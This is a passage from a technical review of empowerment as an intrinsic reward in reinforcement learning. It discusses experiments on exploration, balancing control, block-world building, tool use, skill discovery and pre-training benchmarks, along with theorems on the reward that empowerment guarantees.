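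Lidayan and colleagues used a richer game, Crafter, in which a player on a two-dimensional map gathers food, collects materials, builds tools and fights monsters. They analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, none of whom had seen the game before. Participants could play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average, and children more than 1,300.

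The researchers measured exploration by the share of the map a player visited and by the number of achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting coal. They compared the players with three kinds of trained agent, with 13 runs of a million steps for each kind. One kind learned from an entropy reward called APT, another from NovelD, which rewards crossing from familiar to unfamiliar states, and the third from a task reward for achievements. They didn't train an agent on empowerment because it would have taken too much computation.

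Adults explored more than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure. The NovelD agents did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. It is hard to attribute these differences to motives alone, because the people had years of experience with objects and other games, while the agents had far more time in Crafter. Over half of the adults and about three-quarters of the children had played *Minecraft*, which Crafter resembles, but the researchers found that this made little difference.

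Lidayan and colleagues then calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's recorded actions. In adults, all three were significantly related to the achievement-based scores. In children, entropy and empowerment were related to the overall achievement scores, but information gain was not. The article shows the slopes in graphs but gives no correlation coefficients, so it is harder to judge how strong these relationships are than whether they are statistically significant. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had found no significant relationship between information gain and exploration in adults either in the preprint of the same title. Because the adult result changed between the two versions, it needs to be tested in a larger sample.

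Players' entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while their empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might do best with a reward for variety early on and a reward for control later, but they did not train an agent to test this in their Crafter study. Magrans de Abril and Kanai used the same order.

The way the researchers calculated empowerment explains part of the result. They built a table of each player's transitions, assumed that untried actions had uniformly random results, and added up the empowerment of all states. A player who had never made a pickaxe therefore got no credit for what a pickaxe can do. The state also included the player's inventory, so collecting or making something new usually created a new state. As a result, players who reach more achievements tend to have more total empowerment, even if they weren't seeking control.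 Total empowerment also rose steadily over time because the table filled up as people played.

A trained agent's score on a signal is weak evidence of what motivated it. NovelD agents ended with more empowerment than the children, although they were not rewarded for control, so high empowerment can be a by-product of seeking something else. An agent can also pursue a signal without scoring well on it. The APT agents learned from an entropy reward but had lower measured entropy than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues think this is because APT calculated entropy from the agent's raw observations, while their own measure used a simplified description of the state.

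Children may also have used a motive that none of the three signals measures. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis, those who expressed goals more often, such as wanting to collect stone, also reached more achievements per episode. The correlation was strong (0.80), but ten children are too few for a precise estimate. Stating goals might have helped the children explore, or children who were keener to explore might have stated goals more often.

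In most games, exploring, learning and gaining control go together, so these motives would be hard to tell apart even with a large sample. A better experiment would put people in an environment where the signals lead to different actions, which is partly why Gruaz and colleagues designed their environment generator. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that human exploration was driven mainly by novelty in an environment whose states were arranged roughly in a line, with traps that sent people back. In the simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, novelty was among the best signals for exploring such a line and among the worst when the same number of states branched like a tree. People should therefore explore the tree badly if they always seek novelty, but not if they adapt their motive to the environment.

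## What complex behaviour has empowerment produced without a task reward?

In the tests by Mantiuk and colleagues, the empowerment agent that never left its corner looked only one step ahead and had to learn about its world as it went. In other studies, agents with longer horizons and an accurate world model have balanced poles, built bridges and dug shelters without any task reward. These agents all maximised potential empowerment in small simulated worlds. Learned walking and running look more impressive, but they come from methods that maximise effective empowerment or something close to it.

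### Balancing

Jung and colleagues tried empowerment on three standard control problems. The first is a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The second is a bicycle that falls over unless the rider keeps correcting it. The third, the acrobot, resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can push only at the hips. The researchers supplied the equations of motion, and at every step the agent took the action that led to the state with the highest estimated empowerment.

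| Task | Horizon | Action sequences compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 steps | 125 | Swung up and stayed upright |
| Bicycle | 3 steps | 125 | Rode for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions |
| Acrobot | 5 steps | 243 | Swung up and held a handstand |

The pendulum agent moved almost exactly like an optimal controller that the researchers computed using an explicit penalty for not being upright. The bicycle result is easier to explain, because a fallen bicycle stays down whatever the rider does. Empowerment is therefore zero after a fall, and an agent that avoids this state keeps riding. A hanging pendulum still responds to its motor, so the agent must lift it for some reason other than avoiding zero empowerment.

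*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) explains why empowerment is higher when a pendulum is upright than when it hangs down. At the top, a small push sends the pendulum a long way in either direction, so different pushes have very different results. At the bottom, gravity works against every push and keeps the pendulum close to its resting point.

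Suppose the agent gives the pendulum one quick, small push, and a noisy sensor reads the angle a third of a swing cycle later. At the bottom, the push changes the final angle by 0.91 times the size of the push, in suitable units. At the top, gravity amplifies the movement and the factor is 3.63. If the pushes vary as much as the sensor's noise, the formula for noisy continuous actions gives 0.43 bits of empowerment at the bottom and 1.91 bits at the top.

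This advantage depends on noise in the sensor, because the upright pendulum amplifies random gusts of wind as well as the pushes. If the only noise were gusts that act in the same way as the pushes, the top would offer no more empowerment than the bottom.

Tiomkin and colleagues extend the argument to other systems with weak controls. They connect empowerment to the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly two nearly identical starting states drift apart, but include only the directions in which the agent can push. Their method calculates from the system's equations how small actions change later states, so it doesn't have to compare every action sequence. A controller based on this method balanced inverted pendulums without a task reward.

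An empowerment-seeking agent looks for states that are sensitive to its actions, and these are often unstable. This helps when the goal is an unstable position, but empowerment gives an agent no reason to keep a crane's load hanging still, which is what a crane operator usually wants. Jung and colleagues limit their claim to a class of problems, typically those where the aim is to keep a system "alive" for as long as possible.

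They also tuned the experiments with the desired behaviour in mind. For each task, they informally looked for the shortest horizon that produced it, and they set the noise level and step length by trial and error. Too much noise hides the effects of actions, and too little makes every state score the same.

The acrobot had more direct help. Full pushes in either direction are too coarse to hold a handstand, so the researchers added a "balance" action that runs a standard controller designed for positions close to the handstand. Once the agent had chosen this action, repeating it would have been enough to hold the handstand. Empowerment explains why the acrobot swung up and approached the handstand, but the controller accounts for much of the balancing.

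In a further experiment, the pendulum agent had to learn the dynamics while it acted. The researchers raised the scores of actions whose predicted results were uncertain, up to the maximum possible empowerment. This bonus counteracts the preference for familiar states that kept Mantiuk and colleagues' agent in its corner, but it means that empowerment wasn't the pendulum agent's only motive. The comparison agent used RMAX, an algorithm that explores while learning to minimise a task cost. RMAX divided the pendulum's states into a grid, while the empowerment agent used a smooth statistical model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the model.

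### Rebuilding a block world

Salge and colleagues put an agent in a three-dimensional grid inspired by the game *Minecraft*, where it could pick up, place or destroy one block of earth at a time. The agent had an exact model of the world. It scored a state by simulating 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from that state and counting the different positions where it ended up. It then took the action that led to the state with the highest count.

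The first experiment used a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lowest five layers. The researchers gave the agent one of three bodies and let it act for 1,000 turns:

- A climbing agent, which can step up by one block, dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels.
- A flying agent, for which blocks are only obstacles, cleared the middle of the world and often left the corners standing.
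- An agent that can't climb usually stayed where it was.

The agents all chose actions by the same method, so the difference came from their bodies. Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each body would have in the worlds the others had made. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment than the other in the world it had made itself. The agent that couldn't climb had less empowerment than the others even in its own world.

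The agent's score was also misleading because it included places the agent could reach by digging but never climb out of. If an agent stays on the surface to keep such options open, its score includes options it can use only by giving up the rest. Kim and Polani proposed sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent can return.

In the second experiment, a stream of lava separated the climbing agent from most of its world. An agent that touched the lava died and could no longer move. The agent usually picked up a block one space from the lava, placed it over the stream and crossed. It chose one action at a time, without planning the whole sequence, but carrying the block and then placing it each increased the number of positions it could reach within 15 steps. The agent needed no penalty for dying, because a dead agent can reach only one position.

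The third world had no safe side because lava spread across the ground every five turns. Most agents put down a block and stood on it as an island. Others dug a hole, covered it and tunnelled underground, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent touched the lava in about 50 runs.

All these runs began from the same state, so the variety came from the random choice of action sequences. Sampling also makes the agent give more weight to positions it can reach by several routes, which the exact definition of empowerment does not do. If one random sequence in 1,000 leads to a position, 1,000 samples will miss it 37% of the time, but they will almost never miss a position that one sequence in 100 reaches.

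The agents built stairs and bridges because their score counted the positions they could reach, so Salge and colleagues didn't have to reward each kind of structure separately. They accept that a penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive, but argue that such an agent would have no reason to enlarge its cave afterwards, because only lava would affect its reward.

### Using tools

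In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi of the University of Hertfordshire study whether empowerment leads agents to use tools. They define object empowerment, which measures an agent's influence on one particular object. In their ten-by-ten grids, the agent had to move a can to a waste bin. It could push the can with its body or a broom, or hold it with a picker.

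These agents had a task reward, which was a penalty of 1 for every step until the can reached the bin, and object empowerment was added as a bonus. The researchers trained each agent ten times in 2023 and recorded how many episodes it needed to learn the best solution.

| Situation | Task reward only | With object empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has to fetch the picker | 37,438 | 28,841 |
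| The agent starts with the picker | 15,555 | 11,672 |
| The agent starts with the broom | 52,872 | 37,658 |

The bonus reduced training by 23% to 29%. A bonus for empowerment over the whole environment also cut training in the first situation, to 31,003 episodes. The difference between the two bonuses is about one and a half times its standard error, so ten runs per agent are too few to tell which is better.

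The first situation also shows why the horizon matters for tools. With a horizon of one step, the agent can influence the can only when standing beside it, so the bonus would draw the agent past the picker and straight to the can. With a horizon of six steps, object empowerment is higher beside the picker (4.3 bits) than beside the can (3.6 bits), because the agent has time to fetch the can with the picker and then move it more freely.

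In *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and colleagues extended the method to several tools in MiniHack, a game-like environment. With a horizon of eight steps, an axe scored one bit in the cell where it lay, since the agent could fetch it and either chop down a tree or leave the tree standing. A key and a tin opener scored zero for every object. The program chose the tool with the highest average object empowerment for the tree and used that score as a bonus. The researchers report that agents with the bonus learned more efficiently than agents with only a sparse task reward.

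In both studies, the researchers told the agent which object mattered for the task. A bonus for control over the can is partly a hint about the goal, even though it doesn't involve the bin. The studies are good evidence that empowerment can help an agent find a tool, but they don't show that an agent with no task would learn to use one. Rasheed's doctoral thesis on this research, *Object Empowerment* (2026), lists comparing empowerment with other intrinsic motives, learning it from experience and extending the work to robots among its limitations and future work.

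### A companion in a game

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) used empowerment to control a computer character that accompanies a player through rooms full of enemies. The character was given the rules of the game and looked two of its own turns ahead. It maximised a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), its own influence on what the player senses (0.3) and its own empowerment (0.2).

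In a few small test scenes, the character shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, followed the player through a corridor and avoided blocking the way. When enemies threatened both of them, it saved itself first if the player would only be wounded, but sacrificed itself if the player was one shot from death.

Little of this behaviour came from the character's own empowerment. With that signal alone, it would have moved to the middle of the room and avoided the corridor, where it had fewer ways to move. It followed the player because of its influence on what the player sensed, and it would not have protected the player if the player's empowerment had been given no weight.

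Guckelsberger and colleagues also had to add two rules. The character ignored injuries until death was within its two-turn horizon, so the first rule made a wounded character's actions less likely to succeed, which meant that injuries reduced empowerment immediately. The character also ran away from the player, because it treated all of the player's possible actions, including shooting it, as equally likely. The second rule made it disregard player actions that would probably kill it.

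The researchers found the weights by experiment and judged the results by watching the character. They did not measure how often the behaviour succeeded or ask people to play with it. The scenes show that one formula can produce several kinds of helpful behaviour in a simple game once a designer has adjusted it for that game.

### Learning to walk and run

Agents have learned locomotion through skill discovery, without a task reward. In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots with the DIAYN reward, which favours skills that can be identified from the states they visit. The agents learned the dynamics only through trial and error. Their skills included walking, jumping and running, and in several standard tests one of the skills solved the task.

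Only one of the skills did so. The agent learns many skills at once and has no reason to prefer running forward to running backward or doing flips, so someone has to score the finished skills on the task to find the useful one. The body also narrows the possibilities, because a machine with legs and strong joints that starts each attempt upright has many ways to move across the ground.

Maximising mutual information doesn't require skills to reach states that are far apart. If a sensor can tell two poses apart perfectly, holding a leg slightly higher identifies a skill just as well as walking across the room. Park and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that earlier methods tended to learn static skills for this reason. They changed the objective to reward larger changes in state.

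A later method, METRA (2023), replaced mutual information with a related measure that accounts for how many steps separate two states. It learned varied locomotion on a simulated four-legged robot and humanoid from camera images alone. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) argues that mutual information can still explain most of METRA's success, and introduces a simpler method that performs about as well. Both papers agree that large, varied movements depend on more than making skills distinguishable.

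These results go much further than the block world in that the agents controlled complicated bodies without being given the dynamics. But they are weak evidence about potential empowerment, because skill-learning agents are rewarded for using their control. According to *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025), researchers have paid little attention to empowerment as a signal for training agents before they have a task, except in skill learning.

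### How much did the designers contribute?

The block-world agent built a bridge without being told to, but the researchers had decided that only its position would count towards empowerment and had started it on the smaller side of the lava. Empowerment produces different behaviour when agents sense other things. Salge and colleagues mention earlier simulations in which agents could sense how many others were nearby. Those agents formed clusters because an agent on its own can't change that number, so the clusters don't show that empowerment makes agents sociable in general.

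Every agent needs a body and senses, so this dependence is not a flaw in itself. Climbing and flying agents built different worlds with the same rule, which is evidence that empowerment adapts to the agent's body and senses. But the dependence does make it misleading to claim that empowerment alone produces complex behaviour. The horizon is a more serious problem, because a designer who keeps adjusting it until the desired behaviour appears is using the task to choose the reward.

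The experiments also lack the controls that would show what empowerment added. Neither Salge and colleagues nor Guckelsberger and colleagues report results for an agent that acted at random or sought novelty. The first tool study compared empowerment only with the task reward and with another version of empowerment. In the block world, a novelty agent with the same exact world model might also have built a bridge, since it had never visited the far side of the lava. It would also have had a reason to stay alive, because dying would end its exploration. A better test would be to run both agents for longer, because they should differ once the novelty agent has been everywhere and the empowerment agent still has a reason to protect its cave.

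There is little evidence from outside simulation. Salge and colleagues cite a robot that combined empowerment with a conventional path planner to follow a person. Sharma and colleagues (2020) trained a real four-legged robot to walk in different ways with a skill-discovery method, which is another case of effective empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues write that most research on maximising empowerment has relied on simulated case studies and ad hoc approximations, and has been limited to simple cases because empowerment is hard to calculate.

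The studies show that, in a small world with known rules, an agent that seeks empowerment while looking only a short way ahead can produce long sequences of sensible actions. They don't show that the same happens when an agent has to learn for itself how a large world works, or that empowerment produces such behaviour better than another intrinsic reward.

### Agents that stop moving

Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues, who proposed the maximum occupancy principle in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space*, object that empowerment leads to narrow behaviour even when it works as intended. An agent that has found the state with the most options has no reason to leave it or to use those options. They suggest rewarding the agent for the variety of the paths it actually takes through actions and states. Its reward at each step is

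r = −α log π(a|s) − β log p(s′|s,a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ follows. The weight α sets how much variety in actions counts, and β sets how much variety in the resulting states counts. An unlikely action earns more than a likely one, so the agent does best on average by varying its actions.

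Suppose β is zero, α is one, and an agent on a grid can stay still or move to any of eight neighbouring cells. It earns log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits per step if it picks each of the nine actions with equal probability. In a corner where walls leave only four actions, it earns at most 2 bits. A dead agent has no choices and earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to find food and avoid danger, but only as a means to keep moving.

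Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues compared empowerment with their own principle in a grid of four rooms. The empowerment agent settled into a small subset of the available behaviours, while their agent kept moving through the rooms.

The comparison supports their objection to potential empowerment, though a defender could reply that settling is sometimes right. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who waits in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick, ready to go either way. The objection has less force against effective empowerment, which also rewards an agent for acting. Constant movement also isn't the same as complex behaviour, because an agent that wanders at random around a safe room does very well under the maximum occupancy principle.

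When β is greater than zero, the new reward is higher where the results of the agent's actions are random, a weakness that empowerment avoids. The spinning plate that throws an agent onto one of five cells gives it no empowerment, but with β = 1 it would add 2.32 bits to the new reward every time. Setting β to zero removes this direct reward for randomness.

### Capture by a controllable object

Empowerment protects an agent from the noisy television, but not from a television with a remote control. Belikov argues that any controllable object with many states can capture an empowerment-seeking agent. For example, the ten-by-ten maze could contain a combination lock with four ten-digit dials. If the agent can turn one dial by one digit per step, it can set any of the 10,000 combinations within 20 steps, which gives it at least 13.3 bits of empowerment beside the lock. Its position in the maze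 gives it at most 6.64 bits. The agent would therefore stay by the lock, whether or not the lock opened anything. A curious agent would eventually learn how the dials work and lose interest, but learning doesn't reduce the empowerment they provide.

The agents in the block world could not fall into this trap because their score counted only their own position. A designer can prevent it by leaving the lock out of what the agent senses, but must then decide in advance which kinds of control are worth having. Salge and colleagues suggest extending the sensors to nearby blocks so that agents build a greater variety of structures, but this would also let an agent raise its score by rearranging blocks with no further benefit.

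Belikov proposes limiting the agent's energy so that it can't manipulate an object forever. Nobody has tested this. It would probably work better for heavy objects than for light ones, since turning a small dial takes little energy.

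## Does seeking empowerment prepare an agent for later tasks?

An agent beside a combination lock has thousands of options, but they will help it later only if its task involves the lock. Salge, Glackin and Polani were more optimistic about options in general. Their AI Empowerment Hypothesis, quoted by Ji and colleagues, proposed that empowerment is a "task-independent motivation" that produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. Similarly, someone who doesn't know where they will need to travel is better off living near a railway junction than at the end of a branch line.

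Empowerment could prepare an agent in two ways. Seeking potential empowerment could put the agent in a good position when a task arrives. Practising effective empowerment could give it skills that turn out to be useful.

### The distance to the furthest future

Ji and colleagues describe potential empowerment geometrically. Each skill that an agent could follow from a starting state s₀ gives a probability distribution over the states where it might be at a random later time. Together, these distributions form the set of futures the agent can reach. Potential empowerment is the radius of this set:

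E_pot(s₀) = min over q of max over p of KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is any reachable distribution, q is a candidate centre, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence acts as the distance between them. The best centre minimises the distance to the reachable distribution furthest from it, and that minimum distance is the empowerment.

Suppose an agent has four skills, and each leads with certainty to a different state. The best centre gives each state a probability of 1/4, so every future is ln 4 = 1.386 nats away. If the centre gave one state a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the first would be only 0.92 nats away, but the other three would be 1.61 nats away. The radius also explains why the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm stopped where it did in the waiting and jumping example, where the best mixture put both actions 0.322 bits from the average result.

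The state with the largest radius can differ from the physical centre of a room. Ji and colleagues show this in a five-by-five grid with a hallway, where a key at the top of the hallway gives the agent access to areas it otherwise can't enter. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment starts at the bottom, fetches the key and then settles in the central cell. From that same cell, the agent can reach more of the grid with the key than without it.

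Doorways can be central for a similar reason. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment measures how much committing to a suitable skill reduces the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a future state, averaged on a logarithmic scale. In the example with four skills, an agent needs four attempts on average to reach a given state if it picks a skill at random each time, but only one if it commits to the right skill. The logarithm of this ratio is again 1.386. In an eight-by-eight grid with a dividing wall, empowerment over a long horizon was highest at the opening in the wall. Over a short horizon, the middle of each side also scored well.

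These examples are small enough that the researchers could calculate everything from the known rules of the grid. The examples support the intuition about the railway junction, but they don't yet involve a task.

### A guaranteed minimum reward

Ji and colleagues then ask how much reward an agent can expect if it learns its skills before it is told the task. They assume that the world has a finite number of states and that each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Once the agent knows the rewards, it picks the skill with the highest expected reward. A skill chosen before the rewards are known would earn zero on average, so any expected reward above zero comes from choosing once they are known.

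Let J be the average reward of the best skill, and let I be the mutual information between the agent's skill and its future state, in nats. The theorem states that

J ≥ I / (c√(2π))

where c is a constant of about 0.8. The denominator is about 2, so each nat guarantees roughly half a unit of reward. The proof has two steps:

1. The best skill earns at least as much as the better of two alternatives, which are one particular skill and the average of all the skills. Both earn zero on average, so the better one earns half the average gap between them. The gap follows a normal distribution, and if its standard deviation is σ, half its average size is σ/√(2π).
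2. The mutual information is at most c times the typical size of σ across the skills. A large I therefore requires large gaps, and large gaps guarantee reward.

With four perfectly distinguishable futures, I is 1.386 nats and the guaranteed minimum is about 0.69, but the true average is higher. Ji and colleagues set the variance of each reward equal to the number of states, so that dividing the same world into finer states doesn't change the spread of the returns. If we count only the four final states, each reward has a standard deviation of 2, and the best of the four rewards averages 2.06.

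| Distinguishable futures | Mutual information | Guaranteed minimum | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 nats | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.386 nats | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 4.605 nats | 2.28 | 25.1 |

The guarantee becomes less informative as the number of futures grows, because the first step of the proof compares one skill with the average, while the agent can choose any skill. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, and also that the guarantee was closer to the true average when the agent's actions were more reliable.

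The theorem partly confirms the hypothesis, since more control guarantees more reward on an unknown task. But the theorem assumes that the agent can identify its best skill for the task without having to search for it. An agent that learns about a task only by trying its skills would have to search, and having more skills would make the search longer.

### When more empowerment brings less reward

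A higher guaranteed minimum doesn't mean a higher reward. Ji and colleagues compare two starting points. From the first, two skills always reach two different targets. From the second, three skills each aim at a different target, reaching it with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60.

| Starting state | Empowerment | Average reward of the best skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two reliable outcomes | 1 bit | 0.80 |
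| Three less reliable outcomes | 0.57 bits | 0.95 |

An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the two reliable outcomes to the three less reliable ones, but an agent with the three earns more reward on average. Three targets are more likely to include one with a very high reward, and the agent still gets most of that reward if it sometimes misses. Overlap between outcomes reduces mutual information more sharply than it reduces reward, because a miss makes it harder to tell which skill the agent used.

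Which case does better in this example depends on how the rewards are scaled. Ji and colleagues treat the two cases as separate worlds, which gives the rewards a variance of 2 in one and 3 in the other. If the variance is 1 in both, the two reliable outcomes give a slightly higher average reward, 0.564 compared with 0.550. The three skills do better again if each reaches its own target 80% of the time and each of the other two targets 10% of the time. Their average reward is then 0.592, while empowerment is still only 0.66 bits. The conclusion therefore holds, but Ji and colleagues' example doesn't establish it for two starting states in the same world.

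The guarantee fails altogether in continuous worlds with smooth rewards, which change only gradually from place to place. Suppose a robot arm has 1,000 skills, each of which moves its tip to a different point within a millimetre of the same spot. If its sensors can distinguish the points and γ is 0.95, its empowerment is at least 0.95 × ln 1,000 = 6.56 nats. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the returns of any two skills differ by less than 0.002. Even with unlimited empowerment in this region, the arm would gain almost nothing from choosing between its skills. The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes an independently drawn reward for every state, so neighbouring states can have completely different rewards.

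Limiting the precision of the sensors would reduce the arm's empowerment, but it wouldn't help with tasks that favour particular states. Suppose an agent has 10,000 skills, each of which sets the combination lock to a different number but leaves the agent in the same place. If the reward in every later task depends only on where the agent stands, all its skills earn the same reward. Ji and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for any amount of mutual information. Their guarantee is proportional to how much the rewards vary in the direction where they vary least, so it disappears when that variation is zero.

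This second failure matters more for practical use. In a house, tasks might involve dishes, doors and laundry, but seldom the exact arrangement of dust on a shelf. A designer who knows this can prepare an agent better by choosing what it should learn to control. Empowerment is most useful as preparation when nobody knows anything about the coming task, and the designer of a real robot usually knows something. (Averaging over unknown goals is also one way to define power, which is why the same mathematics appears in arguments about safety.)

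### What a set of skills can cover

The theorem about guaranteed reward applies to whatever skills the agent has. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) show that if an agent maximises the mutual information between its skills and the states it visits, every skill it learns is the best possible policy for some reward. The agent therefore doesn't waste any skills on behaviour that could never be optimal.

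But the skills can't cover every reward. Under a mild condition, the agent learns at most one distinct skill per state, and any further codes the designer provides duplicate existing skills. The number of policies that might be needed can be exponentially larger. In a world with ten states and four actions, the agent would learn at most ten skills, while up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) different policies could each be optimal for some reward. In one of the paper's examples, the agent learns only two skills in a three-state world because a third would lower the mutual information.

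An agent that only picks its best skill will therefore often fall short of the best possible performance. Eysenbach and colleagues find it more promising to use the average of the skills as a starting point for further learning. If the agent picks a skill at random, the resulting mixture of visited states is the centre in the geometry of Ji and colleagues, who later built on this work. The distance from this centre to the furthest reachable future is as small as possible.

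"The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning" defines the difficulty of adapting to a new reward as the reward the agent still misses after adapting plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its new and old distributions of visited states. Starting from the average of the skills minimizes this difficulty for the worst possible reward, and the minimum equals the mutual information. With four distinguishable futures, it is 1.386 nats.

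The same quantity therefore guarantees reward in one theorem and is a penalty in the other. The agent studied by Ji and colleagues already has a separate skill for each future and only has to choose one. The agent in the older theorem starts from the average of its skills, so with more distinct futures it may have to change its behaviour more.

The older result also assumes an idealised way of learning. The agent directly adjusts the distribution of states it visits, while a real agent can only change the weights of its neural network and must explore to discover how each change affects the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing skills for more realistic methods of adaptation.

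### The 2021 benchmark

Researchers had few fair comparisons of these signals before Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). Its three simulated bodies are a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a four-legged robot and an arm with a three-fingered gripper. An agent first trains on an intrinsic reward alone for up to two million steps. It then has 100,000 steps to learn one of four tasks for its body, such as running, jumping or reaching a corner.

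Laskin and colleagues used the same underlying learning algorithm for eight intrinsic rewards and ran each combination ten times. They divided the rewards into three groups:

| Group | What earns reward | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Prediction errors, or disagreement between models | ICM, Disagreement, RND | ICM did best from camera images |
| Data-based | Varied observations | APT, ProtoRL | Both led when agents received exact physical measurements |
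| Competence-based | Mainly behaviour that matches a skill's code | DIAYN, SMM, APS | None had the best average score on any task |

ICM is the curiosity bonus that uses features trained to predict actions. The competence-based methods, which are the closest to empowerment, did worse as a group than the other two groups.

The best methods on the benchmark reached 40–70% of the performance of an agent trained on the task itself for two million steps. When agents received exact measurements, starting from random weights worked about as well as most of the pre-training methods. Longer pre-training didn't reliably help, since performance stayed level or fell in 9 of 18 comparisons.

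This poor result for skill learning doesn't refute the usefulness of empowerment in general. DIAYN rewards effective empowerment or something close to it, and none of the eight methods sought states with high potential empowerment. DIAYN may also have done poorly because its skills differed only in small changes of pose, a problem Park and colleagues found with similar methods. The benchmark's fine-tuning method could be another handicap. Laskin and colleagues suggest that better methods probably exist, especially for agents whose behaviour depends on a skill code.

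*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports nearly optimal scores from camera images with a method that learns a world model during pre-training. The low scores of 2021 were therefore not the limit of what an agent can learn without a task. But the paper warns that the environment hardly changes between pre-training and the task, which makes it easier for a world model to help. It also reports that pre-training still helped in a second benchmark with altered visuals and other disturbances.

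Researchers have also combined the groups. CIC, a later method that Schneider and colleagues describe, learns which skills go with which changes of state and rewards variety in the resulting descriptions of behaviour. The 2021 ranking is best read as a comparison of eight particular programs, because the success of a world-model method shows that the rest of the agent can matter a lot.

### Pre-training on empowerment itself

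Schneider and colleagues tested potential empowerment more directly. They calculated the empowerment of every state in a grid, trained an agent to seek states with high empowerment, and then trained the same agent to reach a goal.

Their reward is discounted empowerment, which adds up empowerment over many horizons and gives longer ones less weight:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

In Schneider and colleagues' grid, empowerment at a horizon of 32 steps was nearly the same everywhere, as it would be in Klyubin's maze at 100 steps. A horizon this long adds about the same amount to every state's total, so the shorter horizons still determine which states score higher. The value of λ made little difference to performance, and they used 0.95 throughout. With a single fixed horizon instead, performance was worse when that horizon was very short or very long.

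They also compared two kinds of pre-training. One agent learned to move to states with high empowerment. The other learned to choose the actions with the most informative results in each state, as computed by the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, without seeking states with higher empowerment. Both later reached goals with less training than an agent that started from scratch, and the agent that sought high-empowerment states learned fastest.

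The benefit depended on the learning algorithm:

| Algorithm | Effect of empowerment pre-training |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a simple policy-learning method | Clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with a baseline to reduce noise | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic | Faster learning, but a smaller gain |
| PPO | No clear gain |
| DQN | Faster learning and better final performance, though the difference was fairly small |

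Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes learning less erratic, and that PPO already does this effectively in other ways. They expect larger gains in more complex environments, where learning is noisier, but they did not test any. The results may also differ partly because the PPO and DQN agents learned from images that showed a randomly chosen goal, while the other agents received only their position and trained separately for each goal.

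The experiment matches the theory's assumptions closely. Goals could be anywhere in the grid and no part of it mattered more than another, so an agent that starts learning with a tendency to move towards central places has an obvious advantage. The researchers also computed empowerment from the grid's known rules. An agent that knew those rules could plan a route to any goal without further training, so the result is weak evidence of how much effort pre-training would save in practice.

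They also did not compare empowerment with curiosity or novelty. In the grids of Mantiuk and colleagues, how curiosity and novelty ranked depended on whether the layout was fixed.

### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

Outside small grids, an agent needs a way to estimate potential empowerment without trying every skill in every state. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from recordings of earlier behaviour, which contain states and actions but no rewards and can come from any policy.

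The method trains several networks together. One group predicts where each of 50 skills would lead, using the rule that the future from the present state is that state plus a discounted version of the future from the next state. This rule lets the networks learn from single recorded steps, even if no recording shows the whole skill. A policy network adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart, with a penalty for actions that differ too much from those in the recordings. The mutual information of the finished skills is the estimate of potential empowerment. Garg and colleagues also add a fixed amount of noise to the actions, much as Jung and colleagues did in their simulations, so that skills with nearly identical paths overlap and contribute less to the estimate.

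True empowerment is too hard to compute in these environments, so the researchers checked whether the estimates looked sensible. In a maze, the estimates were highest at junctions and low in dead ends. They fell at the entrances of teleporters that sent the agent to a random place. For a simulated four-legged "ant" with a football, they were highest around the ball. The estimate fell while a robot arm carried a cube, because the gripper had to stay closed. Garg and colleagues adapted four existing estimators to recorded data, and none produced a comparable map. These checks are encouraging, but they can't show whether the method ranks less obvious states correctly.

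The researchers then used the estimates to help agents learn tasks with sparse rewards. Adding empowerment directly to the reward could make an agent stay wherever empowerment was high, so they trained another network to predict the highest empowerment reached at any point in an episode. This way, an agent keeps the credit for visiting a junction after moving on. They also reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training.

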